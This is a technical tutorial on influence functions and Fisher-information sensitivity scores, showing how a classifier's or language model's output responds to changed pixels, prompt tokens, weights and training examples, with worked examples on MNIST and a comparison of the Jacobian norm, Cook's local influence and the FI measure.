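# Influence-function methods for measuring how a trained model responds to changed inputs and changed training data

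## What is changed and what is measured

Influence-style methods estimate how much a trained model's output would change if its input, internal parameters or training data were slightly different. They use derivatives, so they don't require retraining the model. Engineers use them to see which pixels or words a prediction depends on, detect inputs that someone has tampered with, and trace a wrong answer to the training examples that led to it. Statisticians developed most of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, when they worried that one odd observation could greatly change the results of a regression.

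### A model, its loss and its curvature

A trained classifier is a function of an input $x$, such as the grey values of an image, and the parameters or weights $\theta$, a long list of numbers that training has fixed. The function returns a probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for each possible label $y$, and this probability is its confidence in that label. A language model has the same form, where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

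A digit classifier makes a good running example because its pixels and weights are easy to count. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained one on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their model, a logistic regression, has one weight for each pairing of a pixel with one of the ten digits, or 7,840 in all. For each digit, it multiplies every pixel by its weight and adds the products to get a score. It then converts the ten scores into probabilities.

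The **loss** measures how badly the model does on one labelled example $z = (x, y)$:

$$L(z,\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x,\theta)$$

The loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training set, which are also the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) bases its account of curvature on this equivalence.

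The **gradient** lists the slopes of the loss, one for each number that could move:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) \quad\text{for the weights,}\qquad \nabla_x L(z,\theta) \quad\text{for the pixels}$$

Deep-learning software computes either list in one backward pass through the model.

The **Hessian** holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change as the weights move:

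$$H_{jk} = \left.\frac{\partial^2 \bar L}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial \theta_k}\right|_{\theta=\hat\theta}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ are any two of the weights. Koh and Liang interpret this matrix as the resistance from the other training examples to a change in the weights. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss on other examples, so one example cannot move the weights far, as it can in a flat direction. The Hessian's size also makes it demanding to compute. It has about 61 million entries for the digit classifier and would have $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion parameters.

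The **Fisher information** measures how fast the output probabilities change as a parameter or an input varies. Writing $g_y$ for the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x,\theta)$,

$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\, g_y g_y^\top$$

The gradients in the Fisher matrix can be taken with respect to weights or pixels. When they are taken with respect to weights and the matrix is averaged over the training inputs, it is closely related to the Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that, for ordinary classifiers, this Fisher matrix equals the Hessian minus a term that comes from the network's curvature. The digit classifier's scores are linear in its weights, so that term is zero and the two matrices are equal, apart from any penalty on large weights. The matrices differ in a deep network, but analysts often use the Fisher matrix anyway because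 it has no negative curvature, which can disrupt the calculation.

### Three changes to a digit classifier

Suppose the classifier assigns a sloppy 7 80% confidence of being a 7 and most of the remainder to 1. An analyst might ask how that 80% would change if one pixel were darker or one weight were slightly larger. A different kind of question is how it would change if one training image had been missing or had been labeled differently.

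The analyst can answer the pixel question exactly, without retraining, by darkening the pixel and running the model again. A derivative helps here only because there are so many changes to try. Testing every pixel separately takes 784 runs and doesn't show what happens when several pixels change together. The gradient gives all 784 slopes from a single forward and backward pass, and the analyst can use them to work out which combination of small changes would do the most damage. The answer holds only for small changes, since the slope at one point predicts poorly how the model responds far from that point.

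The same approach works for changes to the weights. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, write either kind of change as $\alpha + \Delta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ can be the image, all the weights or the weights of a single layer. Unlike a changed pixel, which affects the prediction for one image, a changed weight affects the model's predictions for every image.

The training-image question is harder because the image affected the model only through training. Removing it shifts the lowest point of the average loss, which changes all 7,840 weights and, through them, the confidence on the sloppy 7. Getting the exact answer requires deleting the image and training again. The resulting change in output is the image's leave-one-out effect, and computing it for every image in the training set would take 55,000 separate trainings. When Koh and Liang compared their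 estimates with real retraining on a small neural network, they cut the training set to a tenth and the network to 2,616 parameters because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. Nobody can retrain a large language model once for each training example.

A derivative can approximate the effect of retraining without one image because each of the $n = 55{,}000$ images has a weight of only $1/n$ in the average loss. Suppose we add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one image. The best weights $\hat\theta$ change smoothly with $\epsilon$, and deleting the image corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, which is close to zero. The analyst therefore computes the derivative of $\hat\theta$ at $\epsilon = 0$, which is the image's influence function, and multiplies it by $-1/n$ to estimate the change in the weights. This derivative depends only on gradients and the Hessian at the current weights. A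 training image is harmful to the test input under study (the query) if giving the image extra weight would raise the loss on the query, and helpful if it would lower that loss.

The same method covers altered images. The analyst moves the weight $1/n$ from the old version of the image to the new one. Koh and Liang point out that the new version can differ from the old by any amount, including a label changed from 7 to 1, because only the weight has to be small.

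All of this assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single lowest point, and that training reached it. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions, but deep networks do not, because their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews work from 2020 and 2022 that found gaps between influence estimates and the results of exact retraining in such networks. An influence score for a deep network is therefore an estimate that needs checking, whereas the slope for a pixel is exact and misleads only when someone uses it to predict the effect of too large a change.

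Researchers have mostly studied these questions in separate communities with separate vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components share the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they vary. That seems right about the mathematics, but the methods are less alike in the computation they require, because training examples are the only one of the three whose exact effect is measured by retraining the model.

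### Adversarial, mislabelled and poisoned examples

Much of the practical interest in these methods is in finding faulty examples, and it matters whether the fault is in the input or in the training data.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST's glossary (2025) places it at the deployment stage, after training. In the digit example, an attacker might change a few pixels of a 7 slightly until the model classifies it as a 1, while a person still sees a 7. The weights don't change, so this is a case of input sensitivity.

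A mislabelled example has the wrong label, usually through an honest mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. In MNIST's 10,000 test images, the software flagged 100 labels and the workers confirmed 15 as errors, a rate of 0.15%. For ten of those 15, a majority chose the label the software had proposed; the others were ambiguous or looked like neither the given nor the proposed digit. MNIST has unusually few errors. The average across ten popular datasets was at least 3.3%, and the rate in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, was about 10%. These rates are for test sets, but a wrong label in a training set does a different kind of harm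 because the model learns from it.

A poisoned example is one that an attacker has inserted or modified in the training data to change what the model learns. Poisoning overlaps with mislabelling. In label flipping, NIST's term for an attack that can change only the labels, every poisoned example is also mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the attacker has no control over the labels, so a reviewer who checks only the labels may find nothing wrong. Koh and Liang attacked a classifier of dogs and fish, trained on 1,800 photographs, without changing any labels. By altering a single training photograph too slightly for a person to see, they flipped the prediction on a chosen test photograph in 335 of 591 attempts.

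### From robust statistics to neural networks

Influence-function methods began with what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, a rule that turns data into a number. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied this derivative, called the influence curve. It gives the rate at which the estimate moves when a tiny share of observations with the value $x$ is mixed into the data. As $x$ gets more extreme, that rate grows without limit for the mean but levels off for the median. The median is robust in this precise sense.

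Three years later Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked the deletion question directly: how far do the fitted coefficients move if one observation goes? The answer, now called Cook's distance, measures that move against the statistical uncertainty in the coefficients. It looks as if it should need a new regression for every observation, but the algebra collapses to

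$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, $t_i$ is the error on observation $i$ in units of its standard error, and $v_i$ is its leverage, which is high when its explanatory variables are unusual. Everything in the formula comes from the one regression already done, and the result is exact.

Cook tested his distance measure on a regression of employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The standardised error was largest for 1956 and the leverage was highest for 1962, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the largest distance, with $D = 0.61$ against 0.23 for 1956. An analyst who looked only for large errors would have inspected the wrong year, and anyone who searches for bad training images by loss alone can make the same mistake.

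Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied Hampel's idea to the same problem. Cook later wrote in *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986) that for diagnostics the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help", and he proposed studying small changes to a model directly. The change could be to an explanatory variable, the assumed errors or the weight of an observation. He measured how sharply the fit, judged by the likelihood, worsens as the change begins.

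Cook's motivating example shows why a derivative can be a poor substitute for deletion. Two observations have exactly the same Cook's distance, so deletion ranks them equally. Yet when Cook lowered their weights slightly, his measure of sensitivity was almost 400 times larger for one than for the other. The less sensitive observation has a leverage of 0.95. The fit stays close to it until its weight is nearly zero, so the derivative at full weight predicts only a twentieth of the shift in the coefficients that deletion causes. For the other observation, with a leverage of 0.01, the derivative predicts 99% of the shift. Most images in a training set of 55,000 should resemble the low-leverage observation, but rare and unusual ones may not, and those are often the ones under investigation.

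These early studies were very small by present standards. One of Cook and Weisberg's experiments had 24 observations and ten parameters. In 2017, Koh and Liang extended the methods for changed training data to neural networks by showing how to approximate the calculation without forming the full Hessian. The methods for changed inputs derive from Cook's local influence. Shu and Zhu extended later versions of it to neural classifiers, but they hold the trained weights fixed, whereas Cook refitted the model under each change.

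### Which score for which decision

The choice of score depends on what the analyst can change. In the table, the Jacobian norm is the size of the gradient of an output with respect to the input. The FI measure is Shu and Zhu's score, which compares the change in an output with the distance the model's probabilities have moved.

| Perturbation | Score | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel or word in the input | Jacobian norm or FI measure, taken over the input | Whether to trust this input or hold it back for review |
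| A weight or a layer of the model | FI measure, taken over the weights | Which of several models to use, and which layers are fragile |
| The weight or content of a training example | Influence function | Which examples to inspect, relabel, remove or collect more of |

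## Computing how an output responds to a changed input

A digit classifier gives a sloppy 7 a confidence of 80%, and an analyst wants to know how easily a small change to the image could change that confidence. The analyst must first choose which values to perturb, which function of the output to track, and how to measure the size of the perturbation. Published scores differ mainly in how they measure size, and this choice matters most because some measures cancel out the steep response to input changes that makes a prediction fragile.

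### Choosing the perturbation and the output

The perturbation is a list $\omega$ of $p$ numbers added to the image, so $\omega = 0$ leaves the image unchanged. Here $p = 1$ for one grey pixel, $p = 3$ for one colour pixel, and $p = 784$ for the whole digit. We can also use $\omega$ for numbers added to the weights. After the perturbation, the classifier gives each class $k$ of its $K$ classes a probability $P_k(\omega)$.

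Most of the measures below give larger scores to larger groups of numbers, which makes scores for groups of different sizes hard to compare. A patch of 49 pixels scores at least as high as any pixel inside it, because any change to the pixel is also a change to the patch. *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2007) raised the same problem for clustered data, where perturbing a family with more members tends to produce a larger effect.

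The function is usually the loss on one label, $f(\omega) = -\log P_y(\omega)$. Because of the logarithm, halving the label's probability from 90% to 45% changes the loss as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Shu and Zhu take $y$ to be the true label when they study training images, and the predicted label when they study a model in use, where the true label is unknown.

Language models offer more choices because each prediction covers tens of thousands of possible next tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of one of several quantities with respect to each token in the prompt. The gradient of a particular next word's **logit**, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, shows which prompt tokens favour that word. The gradient of the length of the model's final internal vector shows which prompt tokens make the model more or less certain,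 because all the logits scale with this length and a longer vector gives a more sharply peaked distribution. Either calculation needs one backward pass for the whole prompt.

### The Jacobian norm

The Jacobian norm is the length of the gradient:

$$\|J\| = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_i}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

A small perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes $f$ by at most about $\epsilon\|J\|$. This worst case occurs when the perturbation points along the gradient.

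Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, use the name for a slightly different quantity. They collect the gradients of all $K$ class probabilities in a matrix $J$ and compute $\|J\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This version describes an average case. If every pixel receives independent random noise with variance $\epsilon$, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\epsilon\|J\|^2$. Computing $\|J\|$ requires no label, but it takes up to $K$ backward passes, while the gradient of $f$ takes one.

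Both versions mix the steepness of the network with its confidence. Novak and colleagues show that if all the logits have similar slopes, the length of the gradient of $P_y$ is roughly proportional to $P_y(1-P_y)$. With the same slopes, an image at 99% confidence scores about 25 times lower than one at 50%. So does an image whose correct label gets only 1% probability, which means a confident mistake can look as stable as a confident correct prediction. Taking the gradient of $-\log P_y$ instead divides by $P_y$ and leaves a factor of about $1-P_y$. This fixes the problem for confident mistakes if the analyst knows the true label, but a confident correct prediction still scores low even if the network is steep.

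The Jacobian norm also depends on the units of the input. Recording brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every slope by 255. This doesn't change how pixels rank by slope, but rescaling each pixel separately can reverse the ranking. Suppose $f$ has a slope of 2 for pixel A and 0.5 for pixel B, and brightness varies across the training images with a standard deviation of 0.05 at A and 0.3 at B. Many pipelines divide each pixel by its standard deviation before training. In those units the slopes are 0.1 and 0.15, so B ranks above A, even though the photograph, the classifier and its predictions are the same.

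Unlike pixels, weights often have no natural unit. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave every output unchanged. The output's slopes with respect to the first layer's weights then fall tenfold, and those with respect to the next layer's weights rise tenfold. Comparing layers by Jacobian norm therefore partly measures this arbitrary scaling.

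### Cook's local influence

Cook's measure of 1986 uses curvature. Imagine the value of $f$ as a surface above the space of perturbations. The local influence in a direction $h$ is the curvature of that surface at $\omega = 0$:

$$C_h = \frac{1}{(1+\nabla f^\top \nabla f)^{1/2}}\cdot\frac{h^\top S\,h}{h^\top(I+\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top)h}$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to $\omega$, $S$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Analysts usually report the largest value over all directions and the direction that produces it.

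Cook applied the formula to the worsening of the fit, which is zero at $\omega = 0$ and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the formula reduces to $h^\top S h / h^\top h$. The loss of a classifier on one image generally does have a slope, and then the gradient terms stay in. For a single pixel with slope $a$ and second derivative $b$ the formula becomes

$$C = \frac{b}{(1+a^2)^{3/2}}$$

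Even a uniform change of units can reverse a ranking by curvature. Suppose pixel A has slope $a = 1$ and second derivative $b = 1$, and pixel B has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. Their curvatures are 0.35 and 0.20. Measuring brightness in units ten times larger multiplies each slope by 10 and each second derivative by 100, so A's curvature falls to 0.10 and B's rises to 7.1. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying $f$ by a constant causes the same problem wherever the gradient is not zero.

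The matrix $S$ is also large, with about 615,000 entries for an image of a digit and 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Shu and Zhu therefore left Cook's measure out of their experiments.

### The FI measure

Shu and Zhu measure a perturbation by how much it changes the model's probabilities, which avoids the problem of units. They took this idea from Zhu and colleagues.

As $\omega$ varies, the classifier produces different lists of $K$ probabilities. The set of all these lists is the **perturbation manifold**, a surface on which it makes sense to measure distance. The squared Fisher distance between two nearby lists is

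$$ds^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(dP_k)^2}{P_k}$$

Dividing by $P_k$ gives a change more weight when the probability is small. A rise from 1% to 2% in one class's probability adds about 50 times as much to the squared distance as a rise from 50% to 51%.

The Fisher information matrix $G = \sum_k P_k\, g_k g_k^\top$ expresses this distance in terms of the perturbation. Here $g_k$ is the gradient of $\log P_k$, now taken with respect to $\omega$. A small step $t$ in direction $h$ covers a squared distance of $t^2\,h^\top G h$. Each diagonal entry of $G$ gives the distance produced by changing one pixel alone. The other entries show how similarly two pixels affect the probabilities. If their effects are nearly the same, the analyst cannot tell which pixel is responsible.

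The same step changes $f$ by about $t\,\nabla f^\top h$. Dividing the squared change by the squared distance cancels $t$, and the FI measure is the largest value of this ratio over all directions that move the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_h \frac{(\nabla f^\top h)^2}{h^\top G h} = \nabla f^\top G^{\dagger}\,\nabla f$$

The closed form on the right comes from changing to coordinates in which $G$ is the identity matrix. The ratio is then the squared slope of $f$ along a unit vector, which is largest when the vector is parallel to the gradient. Changing back to the original coordinates introduces the inverse of $G$.

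The formula needs a pseudoinverse, written $G^\dagger$, because $G$ usually has no ordinary inverse. $G$ is a sum of $K$ rank-one matrices, and the probabilities must add up to one, so at most $K-1$ independent directions can change them. For an image of a digit, that is at most 9 directions out of 784. Zhu and colleagues had advised analysts to remove redundant parts of a perturbation, which is impractical when nearly all of it is redundant. The pseudoinverse inverts $G$ along the directions that change the probabilities and ignores the rest. Ignoring them doesn't affect the result, because $f$ depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't change along those directions either.

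An analyst can compute the measure without ever forming $G$:

1. Run the model once to get the $K$ probabilities.
2. Run one backward pass for each class to get $g_k$.
3. Multiply each $g_k$ by $\sqrt{P_k}$ and place the results side by side in a $p \times K$ matrix $L$, so that $G = LL^\top$.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of $L$. This yields perpendicular directions $u_i$ and the factor $\sigma_i$ by which each one moves the probabilities.
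5. Add up $(u_i^\top \nabla f)^2/\sigma_i^2$ over the directions where $\sigma_i$ is not zero.

For a digit, $L$ has 7,840 entries and $G$ has 614,656. The saving disappears if $K$ is also large, as it is for a language model. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to language models by keeping only the tokens that matter to the task, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question, and treating them as the only possible outputs. This keeps the computation small, but it misses any probability that moves to other tokens, for example when a perturbed model starts to refuse the question. For longer answers they average FI over the generated tokens, and to score the weights they average it over a dataset.

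The measure's main advantage is that it is invariant under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Shu and Zhu prove this by tracking the ratio's numerator and denominator through such a change. The gradient, the matrix $G$ and the direction $h$ all change, but $\nabla f^\top h$ is still the rate at which $f$ changes along the same physical path, and $h^\top G h$ is still the squared speed of the probabilities along it. For example, rescaling one pixel from 0–1 to 0–255 divides both the squared slope of $f$ and the single entry of $G$ by $255^2$, so their ratio is unchanged. Rescaling $f$ does change FI. Using logarithms to base 2, for instance, multiplies every score by about 2.1, which doesn't affect rankings.

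Numerical shortcuts can break the invariance unnoticed. Software treats $\sigma_i$ as zero below some threshold, and that threshold depends on the units. Damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $G$, has a similar effect. A pixel that barely moves the probabilities then gets a score close to its squared slope divided by $\lambda$, which is effectively a Jacobian norm, while a pixel that moves them a lot still gets its FI. Reported FI values should therefore include the threshold or damping used.

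FI is zero wherever the gradient of $f$ is zero, even if $f$ curves strongly there. Zhu and colleagues give a second-order measure for this case, which divides a corrected second derivative of $f$ by the same $h^\top G h$.

### What FI can add to confidence

Invariance has a price, which follows from the definition in a few lines. Take $f = -\log P_y$ and let $s_k = g_k^\top h$ be the rate at which $\log P_k$ changes along $h$. The squared change in $f$ is then $s_y^2$, and the squared distance is $D = \sum_k P_k s_k^2$. Because the probabilities always add up to one,

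$$P_y s_y = -\sum_{k\neq y} P_k s_k$$

Square both sides and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum on the right:

$$P_y^2 s_y^2 \le (1-P_y)\sum_{k\neq y}P_k s_k^2 = (1-P_y)\,(D - P_y s_y^2)$$

Collecting the terms in $s_y^2$ gives $P_y s_y^2 \le (1-P_y)D$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{FI} \le \frac{1-P_y}{P_y}$$

The two sides are equal if some direction changes the probabilities of all the other classes by the same proportion. Such a direction exists whenever the perturbation can change the $K$ probabilities independently, except that they must sum to one. Perturbing a whole image nearly always allows this, because the image has hundreds or thousands of pixels and there are only a few classes.

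So the FI of a whole image depends only on the classifier's confidence. The sloppy 7 has an FI of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ in any classifier that gives it 80%, even if an attacker can flip one classifier's answer by changing each pixel by 1% and needs a change of 20% to flip another's. The same change in pixels moves $f$ further in the steeper network, but it also moves all the probabilities further by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. An analyst can therefore compute the FI from the confidence without any backward passes, or recover the confidence from the FI as $1/(1+\mathrm{FI})$.

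The class probabilities completely determine the whole-image value, whichever smooth function of them is chosen as $f$. For example, when $f$ is the probability $P_y$ itself, the value is $P_y(1-P_y)$.

The argument also applies to weights. For a given image, every layer whose weights can move the class probabilities independently has the same FI as the image and the full set of weights. Shu and Zhu proposed the measure partly to compare layers and whole networks. By this derivation, comparing whole networks by FI amounts to comparing their confidence, and any difference between two layers that meet this condition can only come from numerical error.

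FI does carry extra information when the perturbation is too small a group of numbers to control all the classes. Consider a classifier with $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, where the label of interest is the first, and a grey pixel that moves just one of the three logits. If that logit has slope $a$, the pixel gets these scores:

| Logit the pixel moves | FI | Jacobian norm of $f$ | Jacobian norm at $a = 1$ | Jacobian norm at $a = 20$ |
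|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.43 | $0.3a$ | 0.3 | 6 |
| Second | 0.25 | $0.2a$ | 0.2 | 4 |
| Third | 0.11 | $0.1a$ | 0.1 | 2 |

For the first row, raising the first logit changes $\log P_1$ at a rate of $0.3a$ and the other two log probabilities at a rate of $-0.7a$. The squared distance is $0.7(0.3a)^2 + 0.3(0.7a)^2 = 0.21a^2$, so FI is $0.09a^2/0.21a^2 = 0.43$, which equals the bound of $0.3/0.7$. A pixel that moves the third logit mostly shifts probability between the third class and the others, so little of the change involves the first label.

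The FI of a single pixel therefore measures how much of the pixel's effect goes into the label of interest. Dividing it by the bound removes the dependence on the model's confidence and gives a number between 0 and 1 (here 1.00, 0.58 and 0.26). FI does not measure how large the effect is. A pixel that moves the first logit with slope 1 has an FI of 0.43, while a pixel that moves the third with slope 20 has an FI of only 0.11, although it changes the loss nearly seven times as fast.

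Two special cases make this worse. With only two classes, every pixel that has any effect gets the same FI, because the probabilities can move in only one way, and a map of FI values over the image would be flat. With more classes, a background pixel with a slope of one millionth can get the maximum score, while a pixel with a slope of exactly zero gets zero, so rounding error determines which score such a pixel gets.

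Language models can fall short of the bound even when the whole prompt varies. A model's internal vector has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens (1,024 versus 151,936 in the small model Qwen3-0.6B), so the prompt cannot change each token's probability independently. The shortfall should be small when a few tokens have almost all the probability.

The bound also gives a quick check on an implementation. Dai and colleagues mapped the FI of each pixel in a picture that accompanied a multiple-choice question, using the loss on the predicted answer. The model gave that answer a probability of 72%, so no pixel's FI should exceed $0.28/0.72 = 0.39$. Their map reaches 4.9 around the relevant objects and up to 1 in the background, so it can't show the FI given by the stated formula at the stated confidence. Division by tiny singular values could have caused this, and so could option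 probabilities that did not add up to one.

### Scores that keep the slope

The Fisher matrix is still useful for measuring fragility if the analyst doesn't divide by it. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, fix the length of the perturbation in pixel units and look for the direction that changes the probabilities most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of $G$, and the largest eigenvalue is the squared Fisher distance per squared unit of pixel change. For the grey pixel above, the eigenvalue is $0.21a^2$, $0.16a^2$ or $0.09a^2$ depending on the logit, so a pixel with 20 times the slope has an eigenvalue 400 times as large at the same logit.

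This score again depends on the units, and no formula can avoid that. Rescaling a pixel can give it any slope, so a score unaffected by rescaling can't depend on the slope. The smallest change in brightness that alters a prediction has to be measured in units of brightness. When an attacker or a faulty camera can alter each pixel by only a few grey levels, the grey level is the right unit, and the Jacobian norm's dependence on it is not a defect.

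Zhao and colleagues find the eigenvector by repeated multiplication. For any direction $\eta$,

$$G\eta = \sum_k P_k\,(g_k^\top \eta)\,g_k$$

so the program computes $K$ inner products and adds up the gradients. Starting from a random direction, it multiplies by $G$, rescales the result to length one and repeats until the direction settles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 1.49 for a full decomposition. For the larger photographs and thousand classes of ImageNet, the full decomposition was intractable and the repeated multiplication took 48 seconds. Sampling classes in proportion to their probability, with about a fifth as many samples as there are classes, cut this to 3 seconds.

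The largest eigenvalue of $G$ describes the worst direction, while the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, describes the average one. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, use the trace to estimate how readily extra text in a prompt would change a model's answer. This assumes that extra text shifts the prompt's internal representation equally in all directions, with an average shift of zero. They concede that no theory supports this assumption, so they check the estimate against real insertions of text. They sum over only the most probable tokens to reduce computation.

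### Fisher distance between two prompts

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an **embedding**, a vector of several hundred or more numbers. The rest of the model is a smooth function of those numbers, so the output has a derivative with respect to them, even though a word itself cannot change by a small amount. Replacing a word moves the prompt from one point $x$ in embedding space to another point $x+\delta$.

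The ordinary distance between the two points is a poor guide to the effect of the replacement because it takes no account of how the model responds. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, instead give $\delta$ the length of the movement it causes in the next-token probabilities:

$$\|\delta\|_F^2 = \delta^\top G(x)\,\delta$$

This is the **pullback Fisher metric**, named for carrying a distance between outputs back to the inputs. Its matrix is the same $G$ as before, with the embeddings as the perturbed numbers.

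The metric approximates a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) = \sum_v p_v(x)\log\frac{p_v(x)}{p_v(x+\delta)} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_F^2$$

The divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and positive wherever the distribution differs, so it has a minimum at $\delta = 0$ and its gradient there is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* points out that a first-order score for the change in the whole distribution would therefore be zero for every token. The first remaining term is quadratic, and its matrix is exactly $G$. The network's second derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by the zero gradient, so computing $G$ requires only first derivatives.

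A single forward pass that also computes derivatives is enough to find the length for one replacement. The pass gives the change $d\ell_v$ in each token's logit for a step along $\delta$, and the squared length is the probability-weighted variance of these changes. In the three-class example, moving the first logit by 0.1 gives $\|\delta\|_F^2 = 0.0021$. Half of that is 0.00105, close to the exact divergence of 0.00104.

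Most directions in the embedding space have no first-order effect on the output. In Qwen3-0.6B, a nine-token message has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 embedding numbers, which influence the output only through an internal vector of 1,024 numbers. At least 8,192 independent directions therefore leave the output unchanged to first order. Two prompts can be at distance zero by the metric at $x$ and still get different replies, because a direction with no first-order effect at $x$ may affect the output farther from $x$.

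Replacing a whole word is a large step, so it matters where the analyst evaluates the metric. Cavanagh and colleagues compare three constructions for prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$, with $\delta = x_j - x_i$. The one-point distance uses the metric at the original prompt, the two-point distance averages the lengths at both prompts, and the path-integrated distance adds up lengths along the straight line between them:

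$$d_{\text{one}} = \|\delta\|_{F(x_i)}$$

$$d_{\text{two}} = \tfrac12\left(\|\delta\|_{F(x_i)} + \|\delta\|_{F(x_j)}\right)$$

$$d_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \|\delta\|_{F(x_i+t\delta)}\,dt$$

In the three-class example, the distances differ when an edit raises the first logit by 3, which takes the first class from 70% to 98%. The one-point distance is 1.37, because it is calculated as if the probabilities kept changing at their initial rate, when they actually change more slowly as the first class nears 100%. The two-point distance is 0.90 and the path-integrated distance is 0.87. For comparison, the KL divergence averaged over both directions corresponds to a distance of 0.92.

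In a real model, the metric can also rise between the two prompts, where the embeddings don't correspond to actual words. Measuring the metric only at the endpoints misses such a rise. In tests on two small language models, the path-integrated distance tracked the real change in output best. This distance is the length of one particular path, so it can overstate the shortest Fisher distance between the prompts. All three constructions need prompts with the same number of tokens, matched position by position.

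The amount of computation limits their practical use. With five segments, the path-integrated distance takes six derivative-carrying passes for each edited prompt, while running the edited prompt takes one ordinary pass and gives the exact answer. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this and present the longer calculations as evidence that the geometry is right. Only the one-point distance, the least accurate of the three, can save computation, and only if the analyst computes $G$ once at the original prompt and reuses it for thousands of candidate edits.

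### Matching the score to the question

The most useful first step is to write down the question with its units, since that usually settles the choice.

| Question | Score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the worst small change of a given size raise the loss on this label? | Jacobian norm of $f$ | One backward pass |
| How far could the worst small change move the whole distribution? | Largest eigenvalue of $G$ | One backward pass per class, or per sampled class |
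| How far would random noise move the output on average? | Jacobian norm of all the probabilities, or the trace of $G$ | One backward pass per class |
| How much of a pixel's effect goes into this label? | FI of the pixel, divided by its bound | One backward pass per class |
| How unsure is the model about this input? | Confidence | One forward pass |
| Which of thousands of possible word changes deserve a test? | One-point Fisher distance | One calculation of $G$, then a product per edit |

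The table omits Cook's local influence because a change of units can flip its rankings and its matrix of second derivatives takes a lot of computation. It still suits the problem Cook designed it for, in which $f$ has its minimum at the unperturbed model and the perturbations share a common scale.

An analyst can always check a ranking of input pixels or words with little computation, by changing the top-ranked ones, separately changing a random sample of the others, and running the model again each time. If the random changes degrade the output as much as the top-ranked ones, the score does not measure fragility for that model and that size of change.

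## What input-sensitivity scores have found in images, prompts and weights

Researchers have tested input-sensitivity scores by using them to find odd images, fragile pixels, disruptive rewordings and weights essential to a model. The experiments on whole images should be re-examined, because the FI of a whole image adds no information beyond the classifier's confidence. Confidence can't replace the scores for single pixels, words or weights, because it is the same for every pixel in an image and for every weight.

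### Whole images

In 2019 Shu and Zhu trained two image classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To compare how well FI and the Jacobian norm of the loss detect abnormal training images, they made 3,000 outliers from MNIST. For each outlier, they overlaid two digits of different classes, shifted by up to four pixels, and labeled it at random as one of the two. They added 2,700 outliers to the 54,000 ordinary training images and 300 to the validation set, then trained both networks for 50 more passes through the data.

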